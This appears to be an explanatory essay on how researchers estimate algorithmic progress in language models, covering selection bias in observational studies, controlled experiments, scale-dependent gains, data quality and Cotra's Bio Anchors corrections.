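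In November 2026, Epoch AI's Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry rebuilt the index as a Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to each AI system's possible capabilities (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method gives better-justified ranges for those capabilities and allows direct comparisons between systems. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved scores for systems stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

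Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174. The trend Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models predicted about 168 for that week, and the top of its 90% interval was roughly 174.

The revision treats the uncertainty in each model's score more carefully, but it takes the set of benchmarks as given, so its uncertainty ranges don't account for the possibility that the whole set is unrepresentative. Saturation also remains a problem. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises how the index handles perfect scores. No finite capability gives exactly 100% on an S-shaped curve, so an analyst has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. Replacing it with 99.9% instead of 99% makes the implied gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty 50% larger.

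## Do estimates from many language models avoid the bias?

Estimates from many language models avoid only part of the bias. Researchers who fit one equation to hundreds of models don't have to pick a task that improved quickly, or a single old network as the reference. But developers decide how much compute and data each model gets. If those decisions depend on how good their algorithms are, researchers will attribute some of the improvement to the wrong cause. The resulting estimate of algorithmic progress could be too high or too low, and nobody has measured the size of the error.

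### Separating algorithms from compute

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, along with their loss on three standard collections of text. For 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023, they also had the publication date, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more. The equation they fitted is

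loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b × t)

The first term is the error a model makes because it has too few parameters, and the second is the error from training on too little text. The exponents α and β describe how quickly each error shrinks as N and D grow. The variable t is the number of years since a reference date, so a and b describe how quickly each error shrinks over time when N and D stay the same. Ho and colleagues attribute that part of the improvement to better algorithms and data.

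To convert this to a yearly rate, they calculate how much extra data would have had the same effect as a year of progress, which is a factor of e^(b/β). Their estimates are b = 0.036 and β = 0.040, which gives e^0.9, or about 2.5. For parameters, the estimates are a = 0.004 and α = 0.068, which gives only 1.06. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so multiplying the two factors gives 2.6 a year, a halving time of 8.7 months. After refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the data, they report a median halving time of 8.4 months.

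The 95% confidence interval in the 2024 preprint runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3 down to 1.8 times a year. The later conference version by Ho and colleagues gives about 8 months with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or from 64 down to 1.5 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year from "a 2024 study", matching the preprint's narrower interval.

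The fitted trend may also be unreliable. It implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They note that early researchers were unlikely to have trained models large enough to reveal such a large gain. They also warn that better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

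The data contain only models published in enough detail, so failed training runs and abandoned ideas are missing. When a paper presented ten or more models, Ho and colleagues favoured those with the lowest error and left out minor variants. This selection wouldn't distort the yearly rate if researchers made the same number of attempts each year, because it would make early and late models look better by the same amount. If the number of attempts grew, some of the measured progress may be luck, since the best of a hundred attempts usually beats the best of ten. If companies keep their best recent techniques secret, though, the published models make progress look slower than it was.

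### When developers choose their own compute

Parker Whitfill's objection, in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, would apply even to a record of every model ever trained. The equation assumes that the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, so all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill doubts this because it would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than academics. Developers can also learn how good their algorithms are from small experiments before deciding how large a model to train.

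Suppose that ten times more data really lowers the loss by 9%, and that in a certain year the developer with ten times more data also has better algorithms. Its loss might then be 15% lower than its rival's. The regression has no measure of algorithm quality, so it attributes the whole 15% to data. Applying this overestimate to the growth of datasets over the years leaves too little of the improvement to attribute to algorithms. If the developer with more data has worse algorithms, its loss might be only 3% lower, and the regression would then underestimate the effect of data and overestimate the contribution of algorithms.

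This bias comes from which algorithms developers paired with which amounts of compute. Finding missing cases wouldn't correct it, unlike the bias from documenting only the problems that improve.

To work out the direction of the bias, Whitfill simplifies the equation to its data term. Let g be the true rate of algorithmic progress (b ÷ β), and k the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size. Let v be the variance of log dataset size around its trend, and c its covariance with how far a developer's algorithms are above or below the average for the year. With a very large sample,

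estimated rate = g − (g + k) × c ÷ (v + c)

The estimate is therefore too low when c is positive and too high when c is negative. The theorem assumes that datasets have grown, that more data helps, and that algorithms have improved, all of which are hard to dispute. It also assumes that v + c is positive.

The sign of c is much less clear. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make c positive. But a firm with better algorithms may not need to pay for a large dataset to release the leading model, which would make c negative.

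Whitfill then simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. He set the true rate at 45% a year and ran 1,000 simulations for each of several correlations between dataset size and algorithm quality. With a correlation of 0.5, the regression gave 16.5% a year, and with a correlation of −0.5 it gave 93%. These percentages are exponents, so the true yearly factor is e^0.45, or 1.57, and the two estimates are 1.18 and 2.53. The formula gives nearly the same results if k is 0.95 and c is a quarter of v in size. Whitfill warns against taking the magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much algorithms vary between developers.

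### Is the published rate nine times too high?

Whitfill makes a first guess at the real bias by comparing two values of β. Experiments that train models of many sizes with the same algorithm give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is b ÷ β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the estimated rate about nine times smaller.

The correction divides the exponent by nine, not the yearly factor. A threefold yearly gain is a factor of e^1.10, and a ninth of 1.10 is 0.12, so the corrected factor is e^0.12, or about 1.13. Over ten years, the gain would be 3.4-fold instead of 59,000-fold.

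Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two values could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues had already suggested one such reason. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, the curves from different experiments have similar slopes, so it is hard to tell a large exponent from a small one with their data. An earlier set of experiments had also found that loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.048, close to the 0.05 that Ho and colleagues' model implies, so the gap is very large or almost zero depending on which experiments one trusts.

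Whitfill's own equations also suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. In his model, the regression correctly measures how fast the loss fell over the years but divides that fall wrongly between data and algorithms, so β × (g + k) is the same for the estimated values as for the true ones. The estimates β = 0.04 and g = 0.9, with k = 0.95, give 0.074. If the true β were 0.37, g + k would have to be 0.2, and g would be −0.75. That would mean algorithms became much worse every year, which is implausible.

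A far smaller error would still matter. If the true β were 0.05 instead of 0.04, g would fall from 0.9 to 0.53 and the yearly factor from 2.5 to 1.7. The objection is therefore serious, even though the factor of nine is probably wrong.

There is good evidence that developers differ in how efficiently they use compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted a regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, giving each of ten major developers its own level of efficiency. They estimated that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and that Microsoft was 60 times as efficient. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

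Estimating a separate level for each developer removes the bias caused by lasting differences between developers, but not the bias from differences among one developer's own models. We can't infer the direction of that remaining bias from the unexplained differences between models, because this kind of regression automatically makes them uncorrelated with compute. Developers of larger models seemed less efficient on average, which would fit a negative c and overstated progress, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

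The measured rate also depends on whose models are in the sample. Across all 809 models, Mertens and colleagues found that shared algorithmic progress multiplied efficiency by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or by about 3.5 per year. For the 122 models from major developers, the study's coefficients imply only a 2.2-fold gain over the same period, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. The full sample also contains less information than its size suggests, because hundreds of its models are modified versions of 211 base models.

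### Following the cheapest model

A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each score level, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for low compute. The median line showed the required compute falling by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average across levels gave a factor of about 60. At these rates, the required compute halves every 2.9 months and every 2 months, respectively.

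The slopes for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, and each line used only two to eight models. Record-setting models are also a selected group. Suppose ten equally efficient models come out over a year and their compute estimates are off by up to a factor of three in either direction. The lowest estimate so far will tend to fall as more models appear, even though no algorithm has improved. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200 times a year because a few models had mistakenly low compute figures.

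One critic argued that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, largely produced the result. Many people thought their developers had made up for weaker algorithms with huge amounts of compute, which is the pattern that makes c negative in Whitfill's formula. If such a model is the first to reach a certain score, the next one to match it will look like a breakthrough. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and scored at a similar level, but Epoch AI estimates that it used far less compute.

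Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause, but still thought it worrying that removing them could change the average so much. Many closed models also lack reliable compute estimates, so a model that used less compute may have reached a score before the recorded one. Developers may also have tuned recent models more closely to the benchmarks.

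Scher's figure measures catching up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. It doesn't measure advances at the frontier, which are how much new algorithms improve the best models that developers can build with a given amount of compute. Catching up can be much faster than advancing the frontier because developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Estimates like Scher's usually leave out the teacher's compute, even though the small model couldn't exist without the teacher.

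Mertens and colleagues found a similar contrast. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on one benchmark fell 50-fold. But training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models in the study's first and last periods, and this growth alone could account for the whole improvement. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, so the exact share of the improvement due to compute is uncertain. Catch-up rates are useful for forecasting how soon small groups will have today's capabilities, but they are a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

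### Do the estimates confirm one another?

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence, including his own study, for Epoch AI. The uncertainty ranges of the estimates he charted ran from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. He accepted Whitfill's criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", and noted that every estimate in the chart was observational. His best guess was nevertheless 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That guess covers all training, including the stages after pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text).

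The review also lists an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table adds two figures from outside the review, one from Mertens and colleagues and one from *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Progress* tracks how much developers charge to run openly available models at a fixed level of performance, then removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly factor | Stated range |
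|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, as listed in the review | Equation fitted to loss | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Equation fitted to benchmark scores | 6 | 2–50 in the review, 1–50 in the original |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted) | 2–200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression with developer effects | About 3.5 | Not given as a yearly rate |
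| *The Price of Progress* | Prices for running open models | 3 | 1.5–6.8 |
| Anson Ho's guess | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 |

The range in the row on prices comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which gives the central figure more exactly as 3.22.

Ho doubts it is a coincidence that different approaches all find several-fold progress per year. But Ho, Denain and colleagues, Scher, and *The Price of Progress* all use data from Epoch AI, and Mertens and colleagues use some too. The last two also share sources of benchmark scores with other studies, and Neil Thompson co-wrote three of the seven entries. If Epoch AI's training compute figures had an error that changed over time, it would make several of the estimates wrong.

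Overlap of this kind greatly reduces the value of extra studies. If n equally precise estimates have errors with a correlation of r, their average is as precise as an average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore as precise as about 1.2 independent ones. Even this figure is optimistic, because the formula covers only random error, and adding studies does not reduce a bias that affects them all equally.

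Most of the training estimates share a possible source of bias. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the increase in capabilities that training compute doesn't explain, so any error in the estimated effect of compute also distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that compute and software grew together in the past, so estimates of software progress may include gains that more compute produced or made possible.

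The price-based estimate is the most independent of the group, because it doesn't depend on knowing how much compute went into training. It gives some support to a figure of around 3. But it measures the cost of running models, which can fall for reasons unrelated to cheaper training. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, developers can cut the compute for running a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more to train it. The match between the two rates may therefore be partly accidental.

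### Experiments

Whitfill recommends assigning compute or algorithms at random, so that better algorithms don't systematically get more or less compute. An alternative is to find an event that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their algorithms. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, but only if the shortage didn't also push the developer to work harder on efficiency.

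Whitfill wrote *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) with Anson Ho, a lead author of the study Whitfill criticised. They propose testing how much of the progress comes from data, and randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets to see how much they can innovate with each. The second experiment would show whether a lack of compute holds back research, not how efficient existing algorithms are. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of either kind by early December 2026.

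Researchers have run controlled experiments, including tests by Gundlach and colleagues that swap individual innovations in and out of a model. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, is the closest to what Whitfill wanted. The experimenters took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained new models on combinations of the two. They set the compute budgets themselves, so a recipe couldn't get more compute because it was good.

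From 2019 to 2025, newer recipes and text together made training an average of 1.57 times more efficient each year. Newer recipes alone made it 1.24 times more efficient each year, and newer text alone 1.51 times. But models trained on the Pile, a well-known collection of text, did worse on the test's ten fairly easy benchmarks than models trained on its predecessor, possibly because much of the Pile consists of scientific papers, code and legal documents.

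A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, gives a similar figure. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using the same data and the same eight chips. Gundlach calculates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. A rough allowance for better data raises this to 2.2. The compute for each attempt is part of the result, so developers' choices of model size can't distort the comparison. But contestants can find tricks that work only for this task, and the contest's founder has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to work in larger models.

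Both figures are well below the estimate of 3 times a year that forecasters often take from Ho and colleagues. We would expect such a gap if observational studies overstate progress, but it doesn't prove that they do. The 2026 experiment left out synthetic data and all training after the initial stage, and its authors had to choose which recipe and text should represent each year.

It also used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, while the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶. Some innovations may save little compute in a small model but a great deal in one trained with ten million times as much compute. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing this directly would take as much compute as a leading developer's full training run, which very few organisations have.

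## How much does the rate depend on the scale and the starting point?

The rate depends very heavily on the scale and the starting point, if Gundlach and colleagues are right. They estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed to train a small language model by a factor of only about 20. For models trained with 2023 budgets, they estimate a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. Most of the difference comes from two changes that save proportionally more compute as training runs grow. These figures come from the November 2026 revision of the study, and several differ from those in earlier commentary.

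### Removing one innovation at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system, retrain it and measure how much worse it performs. Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. They swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, tried several learning rates, and counted the FLOP needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A model with that loss predicts poorly, typically giving the correct next token a probability of about one in 200.

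| Modern component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block, not after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms values within each layer | 1.17 |
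| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | Less than 1.05 |

Multiplying gains like these overestimated their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to approximate the 2017 Transformer, the multiplied gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before 2017. All the tested innovations together gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold gain.

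Their explanation is that components from the same period work well together. An old engine may run worse in a modern car than in the car it was built for, so swapping only the engine can exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found almost no interaction between three innovations in a model of about 50 million parameters. The three together gave a gain of 3.48, close to the 3.65 obtained by multiplying their separate gains.

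### Two gains that grow with compute

Even a gain of 21.7 would be far below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues' halving time of about 8 months implies. To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues defined the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute rather than a single number, so the same innovation can cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in a small training run and by a factor of 600 in a large one.

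They trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, mostly with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The exponent α describes how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Setting the losses of the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer equal gives

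gain = LSTM compute ÷ Transformer compute = constant × C^(0.089 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × C^0.33

where C is now the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore roughly doubles the gain. In the experiments, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew to about 26-fold at a loss of 4.4.

The difference in design makes this plausible. An LSTM processes one token at a time and has to fit information about all the earlier ones into a fixed-size memory. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

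The second change corrected a mistake about how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the equations in Gundlach and colleagues' study give about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens under the old rule, but 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens under the new one.

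Using the same published scaling equations, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the correction saves almost nothing at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a factor of about 7 at 10²³ and about 18 at 10²⁴. They did not train any models to check these savings.

The two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1,270. The remaining factor of about 2.7 is the product of 1.33 for improvements to the Transformer since 2017 and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into many subnetworks and use only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2 from other studies.

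This leaves a 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000. In the study's first version, the estimated gain was 6,930, so the gap was only about 3.2-fold. The real gap may be larger, because Ho and colleagues' 22,000 covers 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues start in 2012. With a halving time of 8 months, the gain from 2012 to 2023 would be about 93,000.

### One set of models, two rates

Suppose developers invent nothing new and keep training the same design, a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts, while their compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for leading models. According to the formula above, the gain over an LSTM then grows by a factor of 4.2^0.33 a year, or about 60%. The study reports 63%. Measured against a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the gain is always twofold, so its growth rate is 0%.

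Both rates are correct, but the first is easy to misuse. Multiplying 4.2 by 1.63 gives 6.8-fold annual growth in effective compute, but only relative to an LSTM, which would need 6.8 times as much compute each year to keep up. Developers don't plan to train LSTMs, and their own models improve each year only as much as 4.2 times more compute allows.

The 0% figure depends on the assumption that a mixture of experts always doubles efficiency. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) used more than 300 trained models and found a more than 7-fold gain for a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites another study's estimate of 20-fold and notes that the gain keeps growing with compute in both studies. If so, progress measured against a dense Transformer would be above zero, though it would still differ from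 progress measured against an LSTM.

Even with a complete record of every model ever trained, an analyst can therefore introduce a selection effect by choosing the baseline or the scale after seeing where the gains kept growing. That choice largely determines the measured rate. The LSTM is an attractive baseline because gains over it kept growing. Someone who started from the 2017 Transformer would find much less progress, and someone who studied only small models would find less still.

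*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may also have developed methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. If compute budgets had stayed flat, they might have looked for methods that suit small models, and perhaps found more of them. The slow progress at small scale may therefore understate what was possible there.

Forethought used the study's first version to calculate progress at a fixed scale. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold if compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold if compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The halving time is about 7 months in the first case and 13 in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so a series that began just after the switch would show far less progress at that scale.

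The comparison with hardware also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues give a 32-fold improvement over a decade for Moore's law. The possible 20-fold gain for small models is smaller than that, but the 3,360-fold gain at 2023 budgets is far larger. The size of the training run matters here much as input size does for classical algorithms.

### How far can small experiments reach?

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to about 10²³, a million times more. Over that range, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the estimate. When they changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimate of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without fixing those losses, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes supplied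 most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is more robust than the estimate of the total gain.

Better tuning of the LSTM might also shrink the gain. LSTM developers traditionally used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the study's fitted curve, achieving the same drop by scaling up would take about eight times as much compute, which equals the gain from all the tested innovations together. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and say that the field took years to find the right settings for Transformers. An under-tuned LSTM would be a weak baseline of the kind McGreivy and Hakim found in computational physics.

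Other evidence suggests faster progress at modest scale. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, starting from a model that was already a Transformer. Training time can also fall because a program uses each chip more fully, which may be why the FLOP needed in the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar task, fell by only about 1.6-fold a year.

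Anson Ho, whose estimate the study tried to explain, partly endorses its findings in his review for Epoch AI. He had found the usual rates hard to reconcile with how little models had changed. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two don't look that different as algorithms. He thinks scale dependence explains much of this mismatch and that almost all existing estimates, including his, were misleading. But he doesn't want to rely too heavily on one small study that extrapolates so far. He also notes that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence can't easily explain.

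A reader of an essay on the same subject raised a different objection. Ho and colleagues' data include many models from after 2018, trained at different times and scales, so the regression should have found no progress if later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The reader conceded that the results are very noisy because compute rose along with the date, as Ho and colleagues had warned.

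Sanderson and colleagues provide some independent support for scale dependence. They reviewed published results and classed innovations as compute-dependent if the benefits appeared mainly at large scale. This class had the largest gains, led by the Transformer's estimated 20- to 50-fold reduction in compute. That estimate comes from translation, where a Transformer matched an earlier system with 23 times less compute in one comparison and 52 times less in another.

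Their own experiments are less convincing. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for only 50,000 steps each, when full training would take roughly 600,000.

| Innovation | Class | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
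| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

The compute-dependent methods improved with model size, but neither beat the baseline. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank as models grew, so they also depended on scale. If they kept shrinking, adding up gains measured in small models would overstate progress at the frontier.

Selection affects this evidence too. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, explains in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the team picked algorithms that kept appearing in successive families of models, because those seemed more likely to be real improvements. Methods that helped only small models would have dropped out of that list as model families grew. The team's estimate that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of historical gains may therefore be too high.

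### How much of the progress is better data?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments can't show the effect of better data. They cite a study in which the efficiency of most common web datasets differed by less than a factor of three. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data matters much more than this. His main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2, although their architecture and training setup are practically identical. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of material resembling benchmark tasks, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on random web pages.

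Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence. Qwen3 also had more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate quality. But he proposed a clear test, and a year later Patel and Han ran a similar one in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which combined training recipes and text from different years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

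Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the gains in compute don't multiply. A 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes would make 44-fold, while their joint rate of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over the six years. Counting the data gain first leaves only 1.25-fold for recipes. Counting the recipe gain first leaves about 4-fold for data, which is a nearly even split. The conclusion that the gains come mostly from data therefore depends partly on the order of counting, though data's share is larger either way.

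These results conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues less than they seem to, because Patel and Han use benchmark scores, while Gundlach and colleagues, like Ho and colleagues, use loss on text. Training on educational material can help a model answer exam questions without helping it much to predict ordinary web pages. Two scale-dependent changes could therefore explain most of the fall in loss while better data explains much of the rise in benchmark scores.

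Steven Byrnes relies on this distinction in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training at most about 10 times as efficient since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. He counts better data, longer context windows and hardware-specific engineering separately. He stresses that he has no experience training language models.

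Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit that total, so they show only that his account is possible.

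Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of the faster estimates count the same progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and communication problems between the chips cut the share of their capacity it uses from 60% to 40%. If its engineers restore the 60%, someone might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though that gain was already counted in the growth in chips. A commenter supported Byrnes's argument with published utilisation figures, which had varied by less than a factor of two in six years.

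The same commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only about six of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced. The Muon optimiser, one of those left out, might alone be worth a factor of two. A co-author replied that the study covers only the years up to mid-2023, and that many of the listed innovations came later.

Nobody knows whether the gains from data persist at the frontier. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text, and Forethought cites a paper claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports Nvidia runs with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP each. Changing the dataset raised the average score on ten tasks from 53.2 to 60.1, a larger effect than that of the new architecture in the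 same study. The choice of data therefore still matters at that scale, but this comparison doesn't measure how much datasets have improved over time.

None of these experiments measures post-training, which is an even larger gap. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute. Forethought expects such gains to depend strongly on scale, since reinforcement learning can reward only successes and a very small model may almost never succeed. If so, ablations on small models would miss some of the largest recent improvements.

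## How have forecasters corrected for selection, and were they right to?

The best-known correction probably made its forecast worse. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra argued that algorithms would improve more slowly for transformative AI than for benchmarks, so she lowered her assumed rate of progress. Her argument was reasonable, but if later estimates are roughly right, the benchmark rate was already too low. Forecasters now rely less on such corrections and more on direct evidence of how quickly AI companies are improving their models, though that evidence also has selection effects.

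### Cotra's discount

In the report known as Bio Anchors, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first guessed how much compute this would take with 2020 algorithms, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. Better algorithms would lower this requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets would let developers buy more compute. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s.

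For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's estimate of a 16-month halving time for image classifiers. The same study reported a halving time of about 13 months for mixed-integer solvers between 1996 and 2017. Cotra didn't examine Grace's six domains in detail, but cited Paul Christiano's view that they implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Scott Alexander quotes Cotra's reasoning at length in his February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra thought these sources might overstate progress because each covered a limited task with a clear score that many researchers could work to raise. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers couldn't tune one directly, and savings would have to carry over from work on other systems. A transformative model might also need several partly separate abilities, such as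 vision, language and motor control. If those three used equal shares of the compute, halving the compute for vision would lower the total by only a sixth.

Cotra therefore lengthened the halving times by different amounts for different guesses about the compute required, and limited how much algorithms could improve between 2020 and 2100. In the table, the horizon is how long the model must run for each training example, from seconds (short) to months (long).

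| Basis for the compute requirement | Halving time | Yearly factor | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in a human lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.22 | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 1.26 | 100-fold |
| Human genome | 3 years | 1.26 | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 1.41 | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 1.41 | 10,000-fold |
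| Evolution | 2 years | 1.41 | 100,000-fold |

The limits on total gains are a second correction, and a severe one if progress is fast. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would reach a 100-fold limit in just over four years and a 10,000-fold limit in less than nine. A forecast that corrected only the yearly rate would soon exceed these limits.

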